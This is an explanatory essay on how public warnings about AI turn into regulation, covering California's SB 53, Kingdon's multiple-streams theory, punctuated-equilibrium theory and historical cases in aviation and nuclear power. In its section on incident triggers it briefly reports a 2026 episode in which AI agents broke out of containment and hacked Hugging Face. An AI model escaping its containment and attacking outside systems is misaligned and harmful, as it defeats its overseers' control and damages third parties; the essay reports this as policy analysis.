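# How Prominent Warnings About AI Become Regulation, and Why Many Do Not

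## What a warning leaves out and a rule must contain

Public warnings often come before the regulation of a new technology. In the early 1970s, molecular biologists raised concerns about recombinant DNA, the joining of genes from different organisms. Soon afterwards, atmospheric chemists warned that industrial gases could destroy the ozone layer, and in 2023, AI researchers and company heads signed statements that advanced AI might endanger humanity. Some such warnings led to binding law, others to a committee or a promise, and others to nothing that lasted.

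An elite alarm is a public warning of serious danger from people with standing, such as scientists, executives or officials, that does not itself specify a rule. A policy instrument is a specific means by which a government changes behaviour, such as a statute, a funding condition, a licence or a reporting duty. Althaus, Bridgman and Davis, in *Policy instruments*, count seven types, including money, law and advocacy. Other scholars sort instruments by how much force they use, into "sticks, carrots and sermons". Capano and Engeli (2022), in *Using Instrument Typologies in Comparative Research*, compare five such schemes and find that scholars still do not agree on what an instrument is after forty years of debate. All the schemes treat law as one instrument among several. An elite alarm is most like a sermon, though it need not come from a government.

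### Six questions

In *A Grammar of Institutions*, the political scientists Crawford and Ostrom (1995) proposed a way to break rules into their component parts. Pieper, Virgüez and colleagues (2023) illustrate the method with motorway driving in *The Use of the Institutional Grammar 1.0 for Institutional Analysis*. "Long-distance travellers drive in the left lane" describes a habit, which the grammar calls a strategy. "Drivers may use the left lane if they have a passenger" adds a word of permission, making it a norm. It becomes a rule only if drivers without a passenger face a fine. A full rule therefore has an actor, a "must" or "may", an action, a condition and an "or else". The sentence "AI could cause a catastrophe" has none of these because it is a claim about the world and does not require anyone to act.

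A government that wants its rule obeyed also needs someone to find out whether people comply, and it needs the legal power to act at all. That makes six questions for whoever drafts the rule:

1. Whom does it cover?
2. What triggers the duty?
3. What must the covered party do?
4. Who checks?
5. What follows a breach?
6. Under what legal authority does the government act?

The answers are the rule's policy content. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) describe the design problem more briefly as deciding "which entities must comply with which obligations". That summarizes coverage and duty fairly, but a rule can get both right and still fail because nobody inspects.

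### From a sentence to a clause

Suppose a legislative drafter has to turn the warning "powerful AI could cause a catastrophe" into a clause. The clause here is invented. For comparison, California's SB 53 of September 2025 is a real statute that contains an answer to all six questions. Its text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws.

A rule must replace "powerful" with a test that a company can apply to itself. The usual term is frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, but definitions vary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes any system no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists rival definitions based on dangerous capabilities or on training, and reports that critics call the term hype that pulls attention from present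 harms to hypothetical ones. Governments have mostly preferred a compute threshold, which applies a rule to models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes this threshold as a proxy for capability and risk. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, but not a benchmark score.

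The proxy becomes less accurate over time, however. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the compute behind leading systems doubles about every six months. At that rate, a threshold set at the size of today's largest training run would be a sixteenth of the size of the largest run in two years, and would by then cover companies that worried nobody when legislators set it. SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The legislature conceded in the same text that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks too. The imaginary drafter settles for compute alone: *a company that trains an AI model using more than 10²⁶ operations*.

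The drafter next has to choose a trigger. "Could" expresses a possibility, but a duty has to begin on a particular day, such as when training starts, before release, or after an accident. The drafter picks release. Choosing accidents instead would have required a numerical threshold for "catastrophe." SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. No scientific finding sets the threshold at 50 people rather than 5 or 5,000.

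In 2026 AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke out of their containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California said the episode did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Three of the statute's four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm. This wording came late, in amendments that narrowed certain incident categories to those that result in harm, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

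The warning does not specify a duty. Someone who believes every word of it might want companies to stop training, obtain a licence, run tests, publish their methods or buy insurance. The drafter chooses to require companies to test for one danger (help with biological weapons) and report the results. California's SB 53 instead requires a large developer to write, publish and follow its own "frontier AI framework", a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and the company itself decides what level of capability counts as dangerous. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The drawback is that the regulated company largely determines the content of its own duty.

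Draft rules tend to include little detail on how compliance will be checked. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on compute figures reported by developers, and that none has an independent technical means of verifying them. Checking is also expensive. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that administering and reviewing mandatory reports of cyber incidents would cost the American cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years. When a drafter gives an agency the right to repeat any test, the agency needs staff who can do it.

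Penalties are the easiest part of a rule to bargain over because the amount can be cut without changing the principle. SB 53 caps its civil penalty at $1 million per violation, down from $10 million, according to the Assembly analysis. For the smallest company in the large-developer class, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue, so the drafter prefers a penalty set as a percentage instead.

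A rule also needs legal authority because, unlike a warning addressed to the world, it takes effect in one jurisdiction and under that jurisdiction's constitution. In the United States, a rule that compels companies to publish information must comply with the First Amendment, and Bommasani and colleagues note that courts are more likely to uphold disclosure requirements when the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial". Federal law can also preempt, or displace, state laws on the same subject, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it.

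The finished clause might read:

> A company that trains an AI model using more than 10²⁶ operations must, before offering the model to the public, test whether it gives substantial help in making a biological weapon and send the results to the Safety Agency. The Agency may repeat any test. A company that offers a model without complying is liable for a civil penalty of up to 1 per cent of its annual revenue. The Agency may adopt regulations to carry out this section.

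Two people who signed the same warning and agree entirely about the danger could still disagree about every phrase of this rule. One may think biological weapons are the wrong danger to test for, and the other may distrust any agency given the job. Agreement on the warning is therefore weak evidence of how much support a given clause will have.

Some choices remain open even after a law passes. A year after SB 53 passed, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) still listed several: which companies the policy should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. It also describes the case for leaving some details open, since acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, though waiting may leave people exposed.

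### Bills, orders, agency rules and treaties

The invented clause is so far only a bill, a proposed law. In the United States Congress, it becomes a statute if both chambers pass the same version and the president signs it, or if two thirds of each chamber override a veto. Perry and Uuk (2019) stress in *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process* that the process may distort a proposal, weaken it or turn it against its purpose.

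An executive order is an instruction from a president or governor to the agencies of the executive branch. It needs no legislative vote, but it can use only powers granted by the constitution or an existing statute, and a successor can cancel it. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023, set reporting requirements based on compute thresholds, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Some orders create no new duty for companies. Governor Gavin Newsom's 2023 order, for example, told California's agencies to evaluate the regulatory powers they already had.

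Agencies write rules under powers delegated by statute. These rules have the force of law, but a court can strike one down if the agency exceeds those powers. The powers may be very narrow. SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services adopt regulations that name federal reporting requirements as an acceptable substitute for the state's, which is much less than a general power to set safety standards.

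A treaty binds the states that join it and usually applies to companies only through each state's domestic law. Proposals for AI often borrow from nuclear arms control. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* bases its proposals on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### What can follow a warning

The most common response to a warning may well be no action, though nobody keeps count. Governments can also commission a study or found an institute. Newsom requested the California report in September 2024, and the legislature cited it a year later in the findings of SB 53, so a study can lead to law as well as substitute for it. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release, but by agreement with developers, because no statute requires them to take part.

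Companies may make a voluntary pledge. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that in October 2026 AI developers were beginning to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework that President Trump had laid out. A funding condition is stricter because anyone who takes the government's money must accept its terms, as with United States funding of recombinant DNA research. However, it does not bind laboratories that do not need the grant. A legislature may also pass a binding statute, which is sometimes later repealed. A fizzle is an outcome in which a warning draws attention but leaves no rule, or only one that lapses or is never applied.

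These outcomes do not line up neatly from weak to strong, because a company's promise can become legally binding. Under SB 53, a large developer is liable to a penalty if it fails to comply with a framework it wrote itself. In September 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control over its models, and had not done so. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported the allegation as a possible breach of the statute. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty.

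Statutes can go unapplied. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance even with mandatory reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines. The section of SB 53 on CalCompute, a public computing cluster, takes effect only if the legislature appropriates money for it.

A gap in a rule does not always prevent legal action. The Hugging Face hack was too small to trigger the reporting duty, but it helped lead to a lawsuit against OpenAI. After the hack, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation, served a subpoena on the company and sued it in November 2026. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

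### Few cases, and mostly the memorable ones

There is little evidence on why some warnings become rules. Perhaps a dozen cases are well documented, spread over half a century and very different technologies, and they are not a fair sample. Warnings that led to treaties are recorded in archives and memoirs, so they are easier to study than warnings no legislator took up, which may survive only in a newspaper cutting.

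This selection problem can make an irrelevant factor look decisive. Suppose 10 of 100 warnings became rules, and 9 of those 10 had a famous scientist as champion. If 81 of the 90 forgotten warnings also had one, the share is nine in ten in both groups and the champion made no difference. A historian who studied only the ten successes could wrongly conclude that a champion was essential. Some of the scholarship may have the same problem. Perry and Uuk pass on a list of conditions for putting a policy into effect, among them unambiguous directives, committed leaders and lasting support from legislators and courts. They note that the list comes from successful examples, and failed policies may have met several of the same conditions.

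The failures that people do remember, such as nanotechnology and autonomous weapons, help somewhat, but they too were prominent enough for someone to write about. California, New York and Illinois have all recently enacted statutes on frontier models, but Singer and colleagues report that California's SB 53 inspired the other two frameworks, so the three laws are closer to one piece of evidence than to three independent ones.

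## The multiple-streams theory: problems, solutions and politics

With so few cases, scholars rely heavily on theory to explain why some proposals become law. The most widely used theory comes from *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the American political scientist John Kingdon. The book and its later editions have more than 30,000 citations, according to the International Public Policy Association. Kingdon based the theory on interviews with more than 240 participants in federal policymaking, most of them in health and transport, as Mucciaroni reports in *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process*.

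Kingdon adapted a model of how organisations make decisions from Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen. In 1972 they described universities and similar bodies as "garbage cans", where problems, solutions, people and occasions for choice pile up with little order, including "solutions looking for issues to which they might be the answer". Kingdon applied the idea to the federal government and described three largely independent streams: problems, policies and politics. In his multiple-streams theory, policy changes when someone joins a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics at the right moment.

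### Three streams

The problem stream contains only the conditions that policymakers have come to see as needing action, so many bad conditions never enter it. In *From policy theory to application*, Herweg, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe three ways a condition can get policymakers' attention. An indicator, such as an index of housing costs, may change. A focusing event, which is a sudden, visible event and often a disaster, may draw attention to a problem. Or policymakers may receive feedback about an existing programme, through a formal evaluation or from the officials who run it.

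Somebody still has to persuade policymakers that the condition is their responsibility. The political scientist Åsa Knaggård calls this person a problem broker. Brokers try to get an issue accepted as a public problem and need not offer a solution, so the term fits the scientists and executives who sign open letters about AI.

Proposals come from other people, most of them unknown to the public. Kingdon described a community of congressional staff, agency planners, academics and interest-group analysts who try out ideas on one another over lunch, in papers and at hearings. In passages reproduced in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can As a Model of Policy Making*, he compared these ideas to molecules in a "primeval soup", which collide, combine and often fade. Specialists propose a bill, amend it in response to reactions and propose it again. Kingdon called this process "softening up", and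 it often takes years.

Herweg and colleagues list four criteria that an idea must meet. It has to be technically feasible, fit the values of the people who judge it, have a tolerable cost and have a chance of being accepted by decision-makers. The invented clause on testing AI models for help with biological weapons fails on feasibility if nobody knows how to run a reliable test. It may fail on values in a legislature that sees rules on software as a threat to innovation. Its cost depends mostly on the staff needed to repeat companies' tests. If the governor has promised a veto, the clause is unlikely to become law, whatever its merits.

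The politics stream consists of the national mood, the pressure of organised interests, and the make-up of the government and legislature. Herweg and colleagues give most weight to the government and legislature because these bodies adopt the law. Politicians respond to the national mood as they perceive it, and they can be wrong. Zohlnhöfer, studying German labour-market reforms largely through memoirs, found that key figures had misread the mood. At this stage, a proposal needs only one well-placed politician, such as a minister or an influential legislator, who is willing to assemble a majority.

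### Windows, and why the solution usually comes first

A policy window is a short period in which advocates can push a proposal through. One opens when a problem starts to look urgent, or when an election, a new minister or a shift in public mood changes the politics. In Kingdon's account, interest groups rarely open windows because they put most of their effort into blocking or amending what is already on the agenda. Policy entrepreneurs are people or groups who invest time and reputation in attaching a particular solution to a problem. Once a window opens, they have to join the three streams, which Kingdon called coupling. Ken Livingstone did this as mayor of London when he promoted a charge on driving as an answer to congestion and tied his re-election to its success.

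Kingdon argued that the solution usually exists before the government notices the problem. People develop proposals because they believe in them, or because a proposal would save their job or enlarge their office. They may then "look for a useful problem to come along", according to *Relational coupling of multiple streams* (2022).

Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) contrast fast agenda setting in the United States with the slow production of solutions, and observe that most windows for major change close before anyone can use them. An accident can make a subject front-page news in a day, while a proposal may need years to gain acceptance. Whoever already has a draft therefore tends to supply the policy content, and may have written it to address a different danger.

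Kingdon mainly explained how subjects reach the agenda, but many subjects that reach it never become policy. According to *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026), Herweg, Huss and Zohlnhöfer therefore divided the process into an agenda window and a decision window in 2015. In the agenda window, a policy entrepreneur joins a problem to a solution and produces a proposal. In the decision window, politicians look for the votes to pass it, often by making concessions or bundling it with other measures. Institutional rules, such as who holds a veto, matter at this stage.

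Øvald revised this model in 2024, arguing that the agenda window produces only a commitment to act and that politicians settle the content in later bargaining. Under the 2015 model, an elite alarm with no proposal behind it should not get through the agenda window. If Øvald's revision is right, such an alarm may still lead a government to promise action before it has decided what to do.

### When a disaster changes the law

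Thomas Birkland, a political scientist who studies disasters, found in 1998 that they do not automatically open a policy window. By Signé's account, the effect depends on how much public interest the subject already had, how clear the event's causes and harms were, and whether organised groups were ready to use it. If no group is ready, a disaster may dominate the news for weeks without changing the law.

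American aviation in the 1950s illustrates these ideas well because the dates are well documented. On 30 June 1956 a TWA Super Constellation and a United Air Lines DC-7 collided at about 21,000 feet over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. Both were flying outside controlled airspace, where pilots had to see and avoid one another. According to the Federal Aviation Administration's history *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7*, a controller in Salt Lake City had both aircraft's position reports about 18 minutes before the collision. The reports showed the aircraft at the same altitude and due to reach the same line at the same minute, but no rule required the controller to warn the pilots.

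Mark and Scher (2025) write in *Governing AI R&D*, a legal paper on restricting dangerous AI, that the government created the FAA in response to this collision. This usual short version leaves out most of what the theory would emphasise.

The problem stream contained plenty of evidence before the crash. Air traffic had more than doubled since the Second World War, and 80 mid-air collisions had occurred in the United States between 1950 and 1955, though none between two large airliners. In February 1956, the director of the Flight Safety Foundation said that "no greater evil could befall aviation" than such a collision. This elite warning came four months before the crash and was not tied to any rule.

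Work on a solution had also begun. In January 1955 Nelson Rockefeller, who chaired President Eisenhower's advisory committee on government organisation, complained that nobody had looked properly at the country's future air transport problems. A group under William Harding, a Wall Street financier, reported that December and asked for a larger study. On 10 February 1956 Eisenhower chose Edward Curtis, a retired general, to lead it. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Federal Aviation Policy Under President Eisenhower* describes what followed.

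Curtis was still at work when the airliners collided. In April 1957 he proposed a temporary Airways Modernization Board to develop a control system for civil and military aircraft together. The Cabinet approved it within two days, and Congress enacted his draft bill almost word for word that August. His final report, in May 1957, called for an independent Federal Aviation Agency that would manage the airspace for both kinds of traffic and write the safety rules. The official accident report, by contrast, contained no recommendations.

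Even then, the agency was not about to be created. Congress had asked for a reorganisation plan by January 1959, and Eisenhower (1958) wrote in *Special Message to the Congress* that he had meant to wait for the next session. Two more collisions changed his mind. An airliner and an Air Force fighter collided over Las Vegas on 21 April 1958, killing 49 people, and an airliner and a military training jet collided over Maryland on 20 May, killing 12.

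The next day, Senator Mike Monroney of Oklahoma and the chairman of the House commerce committee introduced bills to create the agency. Monroney had chaired the Senate's aviation subcommittee since 1955 and often criticized existing policy. Harris, in *Federal Aviation Act (1958)*, calls him the law's primary proponent, and he fits Kingdon's description of a policy entrepreneur. His subcommittee opened hearings on 22 May. Elwood Quesada, Eisenhower's aviation adviser, went through the Senate bill line by line and proposed many amendments. The White House mainly wanted the agency to answer to the President instead of Congress and to give the armed forces a role. Senator Edward Thye objected that the bill might create "a dictator over all aviation operations". Both chambers still passed it by voice vote, and Eisenhower signed it on 23 August, 95 days after the Maryland collision.

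The collision that killed 128 people led first to a temporary board, and the one that killed 12 led to the permanent agency. By May 1958 there was a finished plan, a president who had adopted it and a subcommittee chairman who could introduce a bill overnight. Birkland's conditions were also present. The cause was clear, since civil and military aircraft used separate control systems, and people were ready with a remedy. *Air Law*, a law review comment on the Act, also puts the study groups and the Curtis report first, and says it then took several tragedies to make Congress act.

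Kingdon's claim about solutions fits 1958 better than 1956. Reformers had wanted a unified system for years, but the detailed plan that Congress followed came after the Grand Canyon collision. We can't know what Curtis would have recommended without the collision.

The plan was also specific enough to become law. Eisenhower proposed in his message that the agency's administrator write the safety rules, subject to appeal in the courts, and that a separate board determine the causes of accidents. Congress could enact the plan under its constitutional power over interstate commerce.

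### Ethics without solutions in American AI strategy

Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, used Kingdon's theory to study early American AI policy. Schiff started with the 66 key strategic documents from 2016 to 2020 on the federal government's AI website, dropped a duplicate and two that barely discussed AI, and analysed the remaining 63, which total about 2,300 pages. Working alone, Schiff tagged more than 4,100 paragraphs for the problems, solutions, focusing events, indicators and framings they contained.

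Schiff then classed the tags for economic growth, military competition and technical progress as "traditional" concerns, and those for fairness, rights and inequality as "transformative". Topics such as privacy and safety went into a "hybrid" class because the documents often treated them as ways to increase public adoption of AI. Schiff also calculated shares that gave each document equal weight, to prevent the longest ones from dominating.

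Of the 63 documents, 57 framed AI as an ethical matter at some point, but innovation was the dominant frame in 40 and ethics in only 12. Forty documents mentioned at least one traditional focusing event, such as a technical advance or a computer's success at a game, and ten mentioned a transformative one, such as a scandal or protest. Four solutions made up 53% of those Schiff coded: cooperation (mostly between government and industry), research and adoption, access to data, and workforce training.

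Stephen Hawking's and Elon Musk's warnings had received wide press coverage, yet Schiff found almost no mention of such concerns. Artificial general intelligence, the hypothetical AI that could match people across most intellectual tasks, came up fewer than 63 times in the collection, too seldom to make Schiff's list of main problems.

Two of Schiff's explanations draw on Kingdon's tests of whether a proposal is feasible and whether policymakers find it acceptable. Problems such as privacy and bias seem open to technical fixes, so remedies for them look feasible. Plans to reduce inequality or restrict AI as a precaution may go beyond what American policymakers accept. On feasibility, a federal document of August 2019 said there was broad agreement that ethical considerations must enter AI standards, but that "it is not clear how that should be done". Schiff's remaining explanation is institutional,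 in that each agency interprets a general call for ethics in terms of its usual work. The road-safety regulator, for example, takes up vehicle safety but not inequality.

The study cannot establish which of these explanations is right. Its documents come mainly from executive agencies, which may omit a scandal from a strategy paper for reasons unrelated to policy. Another coder might also have sorted the paragraphs differently, and the study ends before the public warnings of 2023. Still, a later study by Schiff, which Signé summarises, found a similar pattern. Public attention to AI on social media influenced policymakers' attention when it concerned the economy, but not when it concerned ethics.

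### Waiting for a risk awareness moment

Some people who work on AI governance think strict rules will have to wait for a "risk awareness moment", after which concern about extreme risks from AI is so high among the relevant people that very burdensome measures become possible, though not certain. Who the relevant people are depends on the measure. An agreement between AI companies might require only their leaders to be concerned, while a national law might require concern among officials and perhaps the public. An accident, an influential book or a series of impressive new systems could bring about such a moment.

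In Kingdon's terms, this is a change in the problem and politics streams but not the policy stream. Those who use the idea accept that awareness is not enough. Governments may be unable to adopt adequate measures quickly, may decide that the benefits of AI justify the risks, or may fail to cooperate because each expects the others to cheat. If the moment comes only when AI is already very dangerous, governments will have little time for drafting. That is a reason to prepare rules early, although advocates disagree about whether legal text or political will should come first.

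The concept is hard to test. If strict rules follow a wave of concern, the moment had evidently come. If none follow, one can say either that it has not come yet or that it came but was not enough.

### Objections to the theory

Critics make a similar complaint about multiple streams. Cairney and Zahariadis describe its use as a "deus ex machina", a device brought in at the end of a story to explain whatever happened. After any law passes, a historian can find a problem, a draft, a favourable mood and someone who pushed for it. Kingdon himself wrote that one can nearly always pinpoint such a person. If no law passes, the historian can say that one of the streams was not ready.

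The vocabulary makes this easier, since streams, windows and soup are all metaphors. Herweg and Zahariadis reviewed studies that applied the theory to the European Union and found that each defined the political stream differently. Other reviews found that most scholars who use the theory do not test its hypotheses. The theory also has trouble explaining why policy in many fields barely changes for decades while problems and moods keep shifting, the pattern that punctuated-equilibrium theory starts from.

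Defenders have responded mainly by defining the theory's terms more precisely. Herweg and colleagues reduce the theory to one hypothesis: agenda change becomes more likely if a window opens, the streams are ready and a policy entrepreneur promotes the change. In their account, the policy stream is ready if at least one available proposal passes the survival tests, and researchers can identify entrepreneurs by the time, energy, money or reputation they invest. Cook and Rinfret, for example, counted climate speeches by Lisa Jackson, head of the Environmental Protection Agency, and found that she gave far more than her predecessors. Herweg and colleagues also want scholars to study windows that opened and led to nothing.

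These repairs help, but "more likely" is a claim about many cases, so no single history can refute it. Researchers also still judge whether a proposal was "feasible" after they know the outcome. A stricter test would record, before the outcome is known, which proposals are ready. In aviation, an observer could have done this in late 1957, when the Curtis plan was public and Congress had endorsed its objectives, and could have predicted that another bad collision would speed up the creation of the new agency.

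### What to expect from an alarm with no proposal

If Kingdon is right, a prominent warning can open a policy window, but a policy entrepreneur can't use it without a workable proposal. The warning will then most likely lead to no regulation, because attention moves on before specialists find a solution that passes Kingdon's tests.

Alternatively, someone may propose a solution designed for another purpose. After a warning about catastrophic AI, that might be a research budget, a training programme or export controls. The resulting measure would refer to the warning, but its details would come from the older purpose. Schiff's documents show something like this on a small scale. Ethical concerns were common in their opening statements, but the solutions were mostly the usual ones of innovation policy.

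A government can also commission a plan when none is ready, as Eisenhower did with Curtis. The plan is then useful only if the politics are still favourable when it is finished or another window opens later. The window for creating the Federal Aviation Agency opened after two more fatal collisions.

The strongest evidence against the theory would be a binding rule drafted while attention lasted, with content nobody had worked on before the alarm. The Airways Modernization Board comes fairly close, since Curtis proposed it about nine months after the Grand Canyon collision. But he had been studying the subject since February 1956, and the Harding group had already done preparatory work.

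## The punctuated-equilibrium theory: long stability and sudden change

Kingdon's theory has trouble explaining why policy stays much the same for long periods. In a 1991 article and their book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), the American political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones set out to explain both this stability and the sudden changes that interrupt it. They took the name "punctuated equilibrium" from the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould, who had argued in 1972 that species also stay much the same for very long periods and change in short bursts.

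### Monopolies, images and venues

Congress and the president can give serious attention to only a few subjects at a time. Agency officials, the members of one or two committees, and the industries and groups with the most at stake deal with the rest, mostly out of public view. In the theory, such a circle of specialists is a policy monopoly when a single interest dominates it. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) write in *Essays on Policy Dynamics* that a monopoly needs an institution responsible for the field and a powerful idea that its supporters can explain simply to the public.

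That idea is the policy image, the shared way people understand an issue, for example as a matter of innovation or of security. Few people keep every side of an issue in mind at once, so a new image can change policy even when the facts stay the same. In *Punctuated Equilibrium*, Cairney (2011) gives the example of smoking. Governments tend to support the tobacco industry when they treat smoking as an economic matter and to restrict the industry when they treat smoking as a health matter. In Congress, agriculture committees oversaw tobacco for decades, but by the mid-1970s health committees were holding more hearings on it than agriculture committees.

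A venue is an institution with authority to decide on an issue, such as a committee, an agency, a court, a state or a treaty body. A subject often has no natural venue, so people who lose in one can try another, which political scientists call venue shopping. Baumgartner and Jones recount in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics* that most of the action that led to the American tobacco settlement came from legal theories that Mississippi's attorney general promoted and others copied. Talbert, Jones and Baumgartner point out in *Nonlegislative Hearings and Policy Change in Congress* that strict rules decide which committee may consider a bill, but that chairs have much more freedom to hold hearings without one. An ambitious chair can also venue shop by using such hearings to claim a new subject.

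Venue shopping does not always favour the weaker side. Immigrants' rights groups in Europe won victories in national courts, but their opponents then weakened those victories by taking the matter to the European Union.

### Negative and positive feedback

While a policy monopoly lasts, it produces negative feedback, in which pressure for change meets counter-pressure, as a thermostat turns up the heating when a room cools. Critics get a small concession, or officials tell them the matter is too technical for outsiders. In positive feedback, each change makes the next one more likely. A newspaper story leads to a hearing, the hearing produces more stories, and politicians who had ignored the subject start to compete over it.

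American crime policy went through such a period in the late 1960s. Press coverage of crime, the share of Americans who called it the country's most important problem, and the number of congressional hearings all rose together. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Afterwards the three measures no longer moved together. Baumgartner and colleagues say they cannot tell which of the three was the initial cause, so it is unclear whether a warning started the process or came after it had begun.

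### How American nuclear power lost its protection

Civilian nuclear power is the best-known case in the 1993 book. According to *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1991), Americans in 1955 believed that the atom would make electricity "too cheap to meter". Supporters also promised jobs, cleaner air and less imported oil. While nuclear power had this image, an unusually closed set of institutions governed it. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated the industry, and a single Joint Committee on Atomic Energy oversaw the commission for both chambers of Congress. From 1951, according to Power Magazine, three members of the joint committee also sat on the Senate's appropriations committee whenever it dealt with atomic matters, so the people who wrote atomic law also had a hand in atomic spending.

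In the late 1960s, some nuclear scientists began to voice doubts about safety, and environmentalists and people living near proposed plants raised those doubts at the public hearings on each licence. During the 1970s, press coverage grew, and critical articles began to outnumber favourable ones. More congressional committees took an interest, and most of the new attention was hostile.

The courts were the next place where nuclear power could be challenged. The National Environmental Policy Act, which Congress had passed in 1969, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions, but it had no special rules for reactors. In 1971, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC's procedures did not comply with the act. Courts also applied the act to licensing decisions the commission had already made, and state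 and local governments used planning laws to delay construction. In 1975 a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the AEC's regulatory work.

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania fixed the public's image of nuclear power as dangerous, but it can't have started the change. It happened in March 1979, and by Cairney's account, companies had already stopped commissioning new plants in 1977.

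The general environmental law also supplied most of the policy content. It required agencies to study the effects of major federal actions, such as granting a licence. Opponents could sue to check compliance, and an agency that lost had to redo the work. Nobody had to draft a nuclear safety bill first, so the case fits poorly with a theory in which specialists prepare a solution to a particular problem and wait for a chance to get it adopted.

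Construction costs also rose sharply, which offers a commercial explanation for the halt in expansion. Pielke (2026), in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, argues that the rise resulted from policy choices, because some other countries built their fleets without a similar increase. If Pielke is right, the political change may have affected the industry partly by raising its costs, though the sequence of events does not show how much of the rise came from regulation. The end of the monopoly stopped the expansion, but most existing plants kept running, and American nuclear output has been roughly flat for the past two decades.

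### Why governments ignore a signal and then overreact

Baumgartner and Jones later looked for a more general cause than monopolies. They started from bounded rationality, Herbert Simon's idea that people decide with limited attention and ability to process information. An organisation can handle more than a person because its departments can work on many subjects at once, but its leaders still have to take up the big ones more or less one by one.

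The result is disproportionate information processing. Governments tend to ignore evidence of danger for years, then notice it and change a great deal, partly to make up for the delay. A government that responded in proportion would tighten a rule a little whenever the evidence grew a little.

Institutional friction, the difficulty of turning information into a decision, makes the pattern stronger. Officials have to notice a problem, agree on what it is and devise a remedy, which then has to get through committees and two chambers, sometimes with a supermajority. Pressures too small to overcome these obstacles build up.

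Jones, Sulkin and Larsen tested the idea in 2003 on 15 American data sets, including stock-market returns, elections, congressional hearings, laws and budgets. According to *Punctuated Equilibrium Theory*, by Beyer, Breunig and Radojevic, all 15 showed bursts of change, which were more severe where collective action was harder. Passing a law is harder than holding a hearing, so a warning should produce hearings much more readily than laws, whatever its merits.

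### The evidence from budgets

Case studies can't show how common such bursts are, because researchers pick cases in which something happened. Budgets offer a fairer test because they cover every programme every year. Baumgartner and colleagues calculated the yearly change, adjusted for inflation, in each of 60 categories of American federal spending from fiscal years 1947 to 2003.

If officials adjusted spending smoothly to many independent pressures, the yearly changes should roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Bursts of change would produce a tall, narrow peak of tiny changes, with fewer moderate changes and more extreme ones than in a bell curve. Statisticians measure this shape with kurtosis, the average fourth power of each value's distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3.

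Kurtosis can distinguish a few large changes from many small ones, even when the variance is the same. Suppose that 98 of 100 programmes do not change, one grows by 10% and one shrinks by 10%. The variance is 2 and the kurtosis is 50. If instead half the programmes grew by about 1.4% and half shrank by the same amount, the variance would still be 2, but the kurtosis would be only 1.

The actual distribution had the tall peak and the long tails. In the figures Cairney gives from Jones and Baumgartner's 2005 book, the most common change was a real increase of about 4%, but 75 of the roughly 3,300 yearly changes were increases of more than 160%. A normal distribution would produce 15 to 20 outliers among that many changes. Later work found the same basic shape in Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Belgium and Denmark, so it does not depend on the American separation of powers.

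This is good evidence against the view that budgets always change by small steps, but weaker evidence for the rest of the theory. A programme that grows from $10 million to $30 million counts as a 200% increase, so small programmes can fill the upper tail of the distribution without attracting national political attention. The shape of the distribution also does not show that a new image or venue caused any particular jump. Baumgartner and colleagues accept that they can predict the pattern for the whole system but not the timing or outcome of the next burst.

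### When attention fades

The economist Anthony Downs took a gloomier view in his 1972 article *Up and Down with Ecology*, which described a five-stage issue-attention cycle. At first a problem alarms only experts. Then the public discovers it, becomes alarmed, and is eager to solve it quickly. People next realise that a solution would be expensive or would require them to change their habits. Interest declines, and finally the subject drops out of view, returning only occasionally. Attention can rise and fall this way without the problem itself getting better or worse.

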